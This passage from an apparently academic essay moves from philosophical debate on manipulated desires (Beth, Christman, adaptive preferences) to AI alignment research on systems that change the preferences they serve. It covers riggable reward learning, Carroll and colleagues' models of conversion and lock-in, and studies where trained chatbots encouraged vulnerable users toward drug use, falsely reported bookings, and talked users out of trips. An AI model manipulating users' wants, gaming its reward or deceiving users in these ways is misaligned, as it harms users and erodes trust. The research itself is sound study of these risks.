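Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends the same conclusion without relying on higher-order desires. He thinks they invite the regress, since a critic can ask at every level where that level got its authority. He considers a harsher story of Mele's, in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably resent her because her action expresses ill will. She treats her own desires as reason enough to hurt another person, regardless of how she came to weigh reasons that way.

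This account of blame is persuasive, but it settles less about endorsement. A victim wants to know what Beth's action shows about her attitude to him, while a friend deciding whether to help Beth clear her weekends for philosophy wants to know whether that would serve Beth's interests or the dean's. Someone could hold Beth fully answerable for what she does and still hesitate to treat her new wants as a guide to what is good for her.

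Defenders of the structural view can reply that the hesitation is disrespectful. Beth now thinks as clearly as Ann does, and if the friend secretly had the brainwashing reversed, that would wrong present-day Beth, as the brainwashing wronged her earlier self.

### Which histories would disqualify a want?

Historical accounts have to explain what is wrong with Beth's past. Many point to bypassing, meaning that her new attitudes arose without passing through her capacities to assess and control her own mind. De Marco first states a simple rule, that an action is unfree if it comes from an attitude acquired this way, unless the person arranged or consented to this. The exception is sensible, because if the unwilling addict asked doctors to remove his craving and they succeeded, few people would say that someone had taken over his will. But the rule counts far too many actions as unfree. Bad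 digestion, a spike in blood sugar or an unexpected remark about one's father can also change what one wants without any reflection.

Defenders of bypassing accounts therefore require a substantial change. Mele's current condition says that a person doesn't act freely, and isn't responsible, if four things are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
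- Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed them, so that the action became attractive.
- Because of the change, she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or can do so only because of other implanted values.

He is thinking of cases like that of a woman who became exceptionally kind through years of effort, then wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer.

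Mele's condition requires only that a person lack a certain kind of past, not that she built her values by her own efforts. Mele is cautious because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values. If Athena is possible and can drop any value she likes, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no history.

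Mele offers the condition as sufficient for unfreedom, so manipulated people who don't meet it may be unfree too. It is designed for extreme cases and might not cover the original Beth, who presumably sometimes wanted to spend a Sunday on philosophy. It doesn't cover someone whose tastes another person shifts slightly every week for two years, because the change isn't sudden.

Manipulation can also leave more or less of a person's old values intact. De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, whose manipulators give her only a powerful desire to punch her friend Jane. Judith still has her old standards, so she can use them to reject the desire. De Marco suggests that she may act on it freely if she has had a chance to consider it and sees no reason to change it. Paul also considers his new values before taking out the loan, but he judges them by other values that were implanted the same night. De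 Marco reports that no bypassing theorist has fully explained how someone in Paul's position could regain his freedom.

One solution, which De Marco adapts from Mele, relies on a value the scientists did not change. Suppose Paul has always cared most about his own happiness. Over the next year, he learns that nothing makes him happier than his children. He now supports his implanted values with one he always had. This is the clearest case of a manipulated person coming to endorse what others made him want, and it is possible only because the manipulation was incomplete.

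### Would she reject the desire if she knew?

John Christman tried to make the person herself the judge of how she came to have a desire. Under his 1991 conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), she is autonomous with respect to the desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

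Christman's account uses people's preferences about how their preferences change as a test. A mushroom-hater's new taste for mushrooms would pass if it came from good cooking and fail if an advertiser had secretly produced it. Christman doesn't need a list of bad causes because the test relies on each person's own objections.

We can also apply the test to Beth. She would have fought the brainwashing if she had known about it beforehand, but she might be grateful if she heard the whole story afterwards. The dean could have made sure of this by having his team implant one more value, such as the conviction that anything that turns a person towards philosophy is a blessing. She could still reflect without inhibition, for as long and as well as Ann, but she would be using the standards the dean gave her.

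Christman could exclude implanted standards from the test, but someone would then have to decide which of her standards are implanted in the objectionable sense. That decision requires another test of origins, so the regress through higher orders of desire is replaced by a regress through earlier stages of her life.

He could instead let the earlier Beth decide. This gives the result most readers want in her case but the wrong result in many others. A man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners may lose his contempt after years of working abroad, even though his younger self would have refused the job if he had known where it would lead. A pianist may love playing although she fought every lesson as a child. Taken literally, the 1991 wording lets her childhood resistance count against a love of music she has had for forty years.

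In later work, Christman asked whether a person who reflected on how a trait arose would feel alienated from it, meaning that she could not accept it as part of her life story. Quante (2012) examines this condition in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* and calls the attention to how people acquire their desires a crucial advance on Frankfurt's approach. The pianist easily passes this test. Paul does too, at least until he learns the truth, because he has already constructed a life story in which he grew tired of being selfish. He might well still accept the change after learning what really caused it.

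Ordinary upbringing raises the same difficulty without a manipulator. A woman whose parents were very strict may approve of how they raised her because they taught her that strictness is good for children. Like Beth's gratitude, her approval relies on values that came from the process she approves of. If that disqualifies it as endorsement, hardly anyone endorses anything, since every adult first judged their upbringing by standards that came from it.

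Philosophers who accept historical conditions disagree about children for this reason. Michael McKenna has suggested that how young children get their first values doesn't matter, because it is luck either way. Mele answers with the example of Mickey, a kind little boy whose values are replaced overnight by manipulators with those of a rascal. When he wakes up, he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Blaming Mickey seems unfair, even though he was never responsible for having been kind. Mele points out that Mickey had learned a little from the results of his own behaviour, and that he probably would not have been unkind without the manipulators. The example makes it plausible that replacing a child's values differs from supplying the first ones, but it doesn't help an adult decide which of her own standards to trust.

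### Sour grapes

Some wants have origins that nobody chose or intended. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He distinguished this process, which happens without the fox's awareness, from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available. Elster asked whether the fox loses anything by being denied grapes he no longer wants, and took the question as a reason not to judge a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants.

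In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner replied that many preferences of this kind are rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose knee gives out might, over two years, lose interest in marathons and come to love swimming in cold lakes. Her injury causes the change, she never decides on it, and she might have laughed at the idea beforehand. It would still be absurd to tell her that she doesn't really want to swim. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them, and the swimmer approves of hers.

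Her case counts against any view that an unchosen or unnoticed origin is enough to discredit a want. It doesn't show that approval always makes up for the origin. A girl whose family keeps her out of school may lose interest in learning and come to think this is right. If her own appraisal decides the matter, her preference is as sound as the swimmer's. Critics of adaptive preferences have people like her in mind. She differs from Beth mainly in that her family limited her options, while the dean acted directly on Beth's mind.

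One way to test some adaptive preferences is to restore the missing option. If someone brings the fox a ladder and he eats every grape, his contempt for them was shallow. If the runner's knee heals and she still prefers the lake, her preference no longer depends on the injury. This test wouldn't help with Beth, because she was always free to leave the office and so has no missing option to restore.

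### What an observer could look for

Suppose that history matters, so that Ann endorses her devotion to philosophy in the relevant sense and Beth doesn't. They would still choose alike and give the same answers about philosophy, and a scan would show the same attitudes in both. No test of Beth's present state, or of what she would do in any future situation, could then show that her devotion isn't her own. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their observer might have learned something by looking inside the poker player's head, but even a perfect reading of Beth's present attitudes wouldn't settle whether her devotion is her own.

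The observer would need evidence about the past, such as what Beth used to value, how quickly she changed, who had access to her, and whether she agreed to it. Old diaries and her colleagues' memories would help a great deal, but the observer would still have to interpret them, because people also change suddenly when they fall in love, find religion or lose a parent. Even an observer who knew every fact about the dean's scheme would have to decide whether the earlier or the present Beth's view of it should count. That choice is a normative assumption, and historical accounts disagree about it.

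Suppose instead that history doesn't matter. The observer's task is then easier, because everything that bears on endorsement is present in Beth now. Clumsy manipulation would often leave signs. Judith is horrified by her urge to hit Jane, and a person who has acquired one new want but kept her old values will probably hesitate, feel ashamed or try to resist. But a thorough manipulator would leave none of these signs. If the dean's team is thorough, then on a structural account Beth does endorse her new life, and an observer who concludes this is correct.

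## What happens when the system changes the preferences it is learning?

The dean changed Beth's values because the new ones suited him. Developers can unintentionally reward an AI system for doing much the same to its users.

Suppose developers score a film recommender on how much people enjoy what it shows them. One viewer loves documentaries about bridges, but few good ones exist, so she rates a typical month of viewing 4 out of 10. Thrillers are plentiful. She would rate her first month of thrillers 2, but by the second month she would have acquired the taste, and from then on she would rate each month 9. Over a year, documentaries earn 12 × 4 = 48 points and thrillers earn 2 + 11 × 9 = 101, so a recommender trained to get the highest yearly score will show her thrillers. It scores higher only because it has replaced her original preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

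The recommender can do this without any concept of manipulation. Training tries many ways of choosing films and keeps the ones that score well, including any that happen to change people's tastes in ways that raise the score. The viewer doesn't need to lie either, since she really does enjoy the thrillers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want.

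The incentive can even work against a user's explicit request. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

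### Choosing which parent to ask

Developers often fit a reward function first and then train a system to collect the reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied systems that do both at once, so their actions can affect what they learn. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on everything the system has done and observed.

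Their main example is a child choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if "doctor". Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows about the parents | Type of process | What asking does |
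|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Reveals an answer that was already fixed |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Gives the same odds whichever parent the child asks, but the choice can change the answer |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Lets the child pick the answer |

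A learning process is riggable if the system's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the system's actions only provide evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

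In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because the reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But the penalty makes this choice worse by both standards, since a would-be banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a would-be doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a guaranteed loss in order to be judged by the easier standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

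Unriggable processes avoid such losses but can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The swap doesn't affect the odds, since the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses.

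They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracted 0.1 from its score, and they counted the mother's answer as correct. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent did best by its own estimate if it never asked. Until it asked, its learning process treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so going straight for the money seemed to be worth half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. By the correct standard, this scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. An assistant with a similar flaw might never ask Nadia whether she wants to lose her craving for ice cream, because its job would be harder if she said yes.

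One way to prevent a system from changing the preferences it is learning is to define them by something it can't influence. An agent that must maximise the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence the process, but one that must maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it is also safe to have the agent maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

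These fixes leave people less room to correct the system later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. But correcting a system's mistakes is one of the main reasons to keep people involved.

The example of the parents is also convenient because somebody has already decided whose answer is correct. When a system changes a person's preferences, the two conflicting answers come from the same person at different times.

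### One person with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues built a model for this situation, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. Each θ stands for everything in the person that affects how they judge what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The model then has two further ingredients:

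- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action *a* will lead from state *s* and cognitive state θ to state *s′* and cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state, which says how the person would judge that step while in θ

A "self" here is a person in a particular cognitive state. Each self can judge any step, including steps taken while the person is in another state, just as a sober person can have firm views about how friends should treat them when they are drunk.

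If one policy is best according to every self the person could become under any policy, choosing it is easy. If there is no such policy, the model is normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to decide which selves count, and the model includes no rule for deciding.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer must choose whether to judge each step as the person sees it at the time, as they saw it beforehand, or as they will see it afterwards. The designer still faces this choice after treating the person's cognitive state as part of the circumstances and using a single reward function that depends on it.

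To say that a system has influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing, and call the resulting course of the person's reward functions the natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of reward functions more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

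This definition is deliberately broad. It covers accidental side effects as well as planned changes, and it counts both a good piano teacher and a propagandist as influencing people. It also relies on a baseline that may be hard to specify. A recommender has to show something, and researchers have compared recommenders with a newest-first feed, random recommendations, and no platform at all. A newest-first feed has no influence if it is the baseline, but it might have a lot compared with no platform.

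### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the model's simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to or stays in his natural state. His two selves judge the system's actions as follows.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | −100 | +10 |
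| Bob once converted | +100 | −100 |

Bob would now want the system to leave him alone, even if he later came to believe conspiracy theories. Once he believed them, he would want the system to show them to him, even if he later stopped believing them. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system's score for each step is how Bob rates that step at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob hasn't converted yet when he sees it. Every later one scores 100. Over H steps, always showing them scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1) in total, and doing nothing scores 10 × H.

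| Number of steps | Always showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

So for any horizon of more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy converts Bob and keeps him converted.

Now suppose Bob judges the whole course of events at the end. If there is only one step, showing him a conspiracy theory turns him into someone who rates that step +100, while doing nothing leaves him as someone who rates that step +10. Conversion now scores higher even over one step, because the objection Bob would have made before he was converted isn't counted.

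Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers settings with two selves, finitely many states and no chance events, in which some action changes the person permanently. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough, because the system loses reward once but gains at every later step. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the system breaks even after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who can change back, but the arithmetic in his case is similar.

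Keeping horizons short, as Bob's example might suggest developers should, would rule out some kinds of influence, because a system that plans one step ahead can't carry out a plan that needs ten. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can also encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a high rating at the moment of the click and then makes people lose trust in the recommendations. A short-sighted system doesn't account for that loss of trust, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

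It isn't always clear how far ahead a system plans, either. A recommender may pick videos one at a time, choosing each for its predicted effect on how long the person will keep watching. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, under fairly mild assumptions it converges on the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

Real-time reward can also favour a change that every self opposes. In another of their examples, a person's original self assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the changed self assigns 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the changed self rates each option 20 points higher, so the system can earn more reward by changing the person. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

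These sums treat 100 points from the original Bob as worth the same as 100 from the converted Bob. A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob would score conversion much lower than −100 if he really objected to it. Over ten steps, he would have to report less than −800 to protect himself. But converted Bob could then raise his own score to 1,000 a step, and the original Bob would need to go below −8,900. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the escalation has no natural end.

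### The reluctant poet

A system could judge everything by what the person wanted when they first met. It would then gain nothing from his later approval, so it would seem to have no reason to manufacture it. This works for Bob if the system meets him before he has converted. If it meets him afterwards, the same rule requires it to keep him converted, and if he comes to his senses by chance, the optimal policy is to convert him again.

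Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a patient's current views, then optimise the chatbot against that model over many conversations. If the patient endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would have come to question them on his own. Updating the reward model from time to time might not help, because a patient whose views are locked in may repeat his earlier answers.

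An assistant that follows the rule can also change the preferences it is trying to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. By Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Derek will then give every further step a score of −10, but the assistant will continue because it is still acting on an ambition he no longer has.

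In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, nothing is wrong with how this assistant learned. Its learning process is uninfluenceable because its instructions were in the envelope before it started. That property prevents a system from tampering with the standard it is judged by, but not from changing the person.

Judging outcomes by Derek's final view doesn't protect him either. The best policy by that standard is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop pushing, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the poetry. With real-time reward, the system leaves Derek alone because his misery counts as it happens, but under the same rule it converts Bob.

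It isn't obvious that the assistant should leave Derek alone. Many people have pursued an ambition that they knew would make them unhappy, and some of them were right to. A friend who respected Derek might encourage him to write for a year. But the rule requires the assistant to keep encouraging him for the rest of his life, even if he begs it to stop, and few friends would do that.

### Eight ways to decide whose verdict counts

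Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each specifying which version of a person should judge what the system does. The table uses their names for these notions.

| Notion | Whose verdict counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Approval of each step as it happens | Converts Bob over three or more steps |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Approval of the whole course in hindsight | Converts Bob even over one step |
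| Initial reward | The self at the start | Doing what the person first wanted | Locks in converted Bob, and keeps Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Doing what they would have wanted at each point | Still pushes Derek, who would have stayed ambitious |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment | Approval of each step, without altering the natural course of the person's preferences | Rules out helpful change, and often leaves only inaction |
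| Myopic reward | The current self | Approval of the next step alone | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen as correct | Doing what that self wants | Needs someone to choose the self, and can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Changes that no self finds worse than inaction | Often permits nothing but inaction |

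The natural shifts rule resembles the instruction about what the envelope would have said if nobody had turned the agent on. It avoids lock-in because people's preferences also develop without AI systems. But a system that follows the rule can't help people develop better than they would have alone, and how they would have developed isn't always good. If Bob was about to find the conspiracy theories by himself, the system would act on converted Bob's preferences from then on.

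The constrained rule adds an outright ban on influence. This also rules out the purpose of some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people use partly because they hope to change what they want.

A privileged self might be the person when calm and well informed, or an idealised version who knows everything relevant. The rule is sound if someone picks the right self, but we still have to decide which self is right. Even the right choice can have odd results. If ambitious Derek is the privileged self, the system satisfies him by turning him into unhappy Derek.

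ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It has two parts. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every reachable self expects at least as much reward from it as from inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward that self θ would expect from policy π. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

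In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the rule allows the system to encourage either career. The rule doesn't require comparing scores between selves, so no self can have more influence by using bigger numbers.

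Inaction is the only policy that passes for Bob. His current self gives every conspiracy theory −100 and every step of inaction +10, so he vetoes anything else. Most people would want this answer, but the veto can block good changes just as easily. The rule counts any self that the person could become under some policy, even a self that only the worst policy would produce. If a system could turn a shy man into a recluse who hates all company, the recluse might veto the system helping the shy man make a friend.

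Carroll and colleagues also compare current methods with these rules. Training a recommender on engagement by reinforcement learning resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. When people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, training on their ratings resembles final reward, since the answer may already have changed how they see it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to win approval by flattery or by sounding authoritative. If each answer counts as one step, though, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions. Without those assumptions, a reward model would probably mix the views of many people, at different times in their lives, haphazardly, which seems unlikely to strike the right balance by luck.

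They also assume that the designer knows every self's reward function and how each action would change the person, yet the eight rules fail even with that knowledge. A real system would have to learn all this from behaviour and statements, and would face the same difficulties as in the example of Nadia's ice cream.

### Why approval after the change proves so little

Most people take it as a good sign when someone is glad to have changed. Carroll and colleagues cite a version of this idea from the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The system's influence on Bob passes this test, because he used to give conspiracy theories −100 and now gives them +100, so he judges that the system has made him much better off.

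His approval is sincere, but it is weak evidence that the change was good. Approval can support a change only if it would have been less likely after a bad one. Suppose a friend helps a smoker to quit, and a year later the smoker is glad. That is some evidence that quitting was good, because people often resent bad advice once they have followed it. But a system that maximises final reward selects changes for the approval they will produce. If it can make people approve of good and bad changes alike, their approval is equally likely in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one happened. The film viewer's delight in thrillers is weak evidence for the same reason if the recommender chose thrillers because she would end up delighted.

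Approval is therefore better evidence when nobody has optimised for it. Even then, the person whose preferences have changed might be wrong to approve, as when people grow comfortable with a bad habit.

According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected to Paul and Sunstein's test because the nudge might have manipulated the person into approving. He proposed requiring people to agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is beneficial. This requirement protects Bob, who objects beforehand, and Derek, who objects afterwards. But it would have ended the pianist's lessons, since she fought them as a child.

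Pettigrew's test can also fail to stop a slow change. A system might move someone from mild scepticism about vaccines to belief in a global plot through fifty small steps, each of which the person welcomes both before and after taking it. Every step would pass the test, although the original sceptic would have been appalled by where they ended up. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's idea to whole policies and takes into account the preferences of every self the person could become, as well as those of the original sceptic, who could veto the whole sequence. But a system that has to meet this standard may be able to do hardly anything.

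Carroll and colleagues describe another proposal of Pettigrew's, that a person facing a decision like this should use a weighted average of their different selves' values. For Bob, the choice depends on the weights. Suppose converted Bob gets a weight of *w* and Bob as he is gets 1 − *w*. Per step, always showing conspiracy theories is worth −100 × (1 − *w*) + 100 × *w*, and always doing nothing is worth 10 × (1 − *w*) − 100 × *w*. Showing conspiracy theories is worth more if *w* is above 11/31, or about 35%. Each Bob would presumably choose weights that favoured himself.

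Paul is more pessimistic, arguing that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. Parfit likewise doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because every judgement comes from someone at some point in that life. Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful about practice than theory. People often do an acceptable job of helping friends and children who are changing, without a theory of which self should decide. An AI system might manage the same, although a friend usually has less to gain from a particular result and can't test a million versions of the same conversation.

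### Corruption and growth with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone, in which case she goes back to being tired.

| | Trainer nudges her | Trainer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | −100 | +10 |
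| Diana when energised | +100 | −100 |

When Diana is tired, she doesn't want any nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

Many people will feel that the system should leave Bob alone but that it may be right to nudge Diana, because changing Bob looks like corruption and changing Diana looks like growth. Yet both cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule based only on this structure must treat the new self the same way in both. A rule that favours Bob's current preferences also favours those of tired Diana, and a rule that favours the preferences of energised Diana also has the system convert Bob. This applies to all eight notions and to any other based only on this structure.

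Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right. She may have good reasons to want peace and quiet, and a trainer that overrides them would be paternalistic. A reader who thinks the trainer should leave her alone can treat the two cases alike. But one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers is enough for the argument, and such pairs are easy to find. For example, a child taught to read and a recruit initiated into a cult might both be grateful afterward.

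A more serious objection is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, while exercise doesn't give Diana any false beliefs, and she might have signed up for the trainer herself. If a designer included these facts, the two cases would no longer have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but answer that in practice it would be very hard to include everything relevant and to get people to express it as rewards.

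The objection is right that the example has limits. It shows that knowing how much each self likes each outcome isn't enough to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, though other information might be. Somebody must also decide that false beliefs discredit a change, or that signing up in advance makes it acceptable, and these are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Their observer couldn't tell whether the switch had changed a woman's wants or overridden them, whereas here the observer knows exactly what each self wants and still can't tell which self to serve.

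*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view from a more practical direction. It concerns people whose moral judgements shift over time, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It argues that designers need to understand the mechanism behind a change. A system has more reason to follow a changed answer when the person has thought harder about the same facts than when they have stopped reading the question.

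### What the model can't say about preference change

Many people would explain the difference between Bob and Diana by what each wants to become. Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to be a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express these preference-change preferences.

The reason is that the reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on the state before, the action, and the state after, but not on the person's cognitive state afterward. Suppose an advertiser shows someone who hates mushrooms an advertisement that has an even chance of making her like them. She doesn't mind seeing advertisements, but she would resent having her tastes changed by one. The action and everything outside her head are the same whether or not the advertisement works. The model must therefore give both outcomes the same score, even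 though she would resent only the one in which her tastes change.

A designer can express some of these attitudes indirectly. If she gives all secret advertising a low score, a system that follows her current preferences will avoid it even when it would have had no effect on her. Carroll and colleagues suggest using reward functions that score changes from one cognitive state to another, which would capture autonomy and legitimate influence more clearly. They also note that meta-preferences would be easier to express if the state contained enough information to reveal the person's cognitive state.

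With that extension, Diana could approve of moving from tired to energised while still disliking the nudge, and Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist whatever he would think of it later. This would distinguish their cases in many important situations. But the person before the change and the person after it would each have their own view of it. After his conversion, Bob might be glad of both his new beliefs and the conversion itself. A system scored on how well it satisfies preferences about change could therefore raise its score by changing those preferences too.

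## What has been measured when AI systems change what people want?

Bob and Diana are invented, but researchers have looked for this kind of influence in simulations, experiments with thousands of people and records of real conversations. Most of these studies measured something close to a want, such as a click, an opinion or an intention, which can change without the want changing. Suppose a man starts going to the gym after a month with a fitness chatbot. He may have come to enjoy exercise. He may also have come to believe that it helps his back, be in a better mood than usual, or have got used to leaving the house when the chatbot's reminder arrives. A doctor could end the visits by correcting a mistaken belief about his back, but could do little to change a taste for exercise.

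### Simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender on five simulated users. At each of 30 steps, it recommended an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned a reward if the user clicked. Each user consisted of three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. They also programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

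The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and did not give it the rule. With partisan users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them articles from the other side, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it collected clicks from users who had become more partisan. It showed the centrist mostly centrist articles, because it could not usefully change that user. A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as much reward. The recommender gained little by polarising people, but it learned that strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

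Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a system sometimes making a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. Researchers can simulate that condition, but a company can't remove its influence on real customers to see what its system would have learned.

The simulated users became polarised because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that polarised them. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and exploit such a rule, but it doesn't show how strongly real readers react. The researchers also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This causes no problem in their model, which includes only clicks and so doesn't measure endorsement.

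Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. About 98% of them gave sensible feedback, and 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else proper advice. It told them apart by cues in the users' descriptions, such as signs that they were easily led. The model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, probably because the test questions didn't contain those cues.

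The therapy chatbot encouraged a want that the user already had. A booking assistant in the same paper came closer to changing one. When the ticket booking tool failed, users gave bad ratings to a chatbot that admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot was prompting users to do what Elster's fox did on his own, which was to stop wanting something he couldn't get.

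Williams and colleagues mostly trained over one or two exchanges, because training over as many as ten was unstable. The manipulation occurred even over these short horizons. But the experiments involved no real users, and a simulated traveller's ratings can't show whether a real traveller would be glad to have stayed at home.

### Writing with a biased assistant

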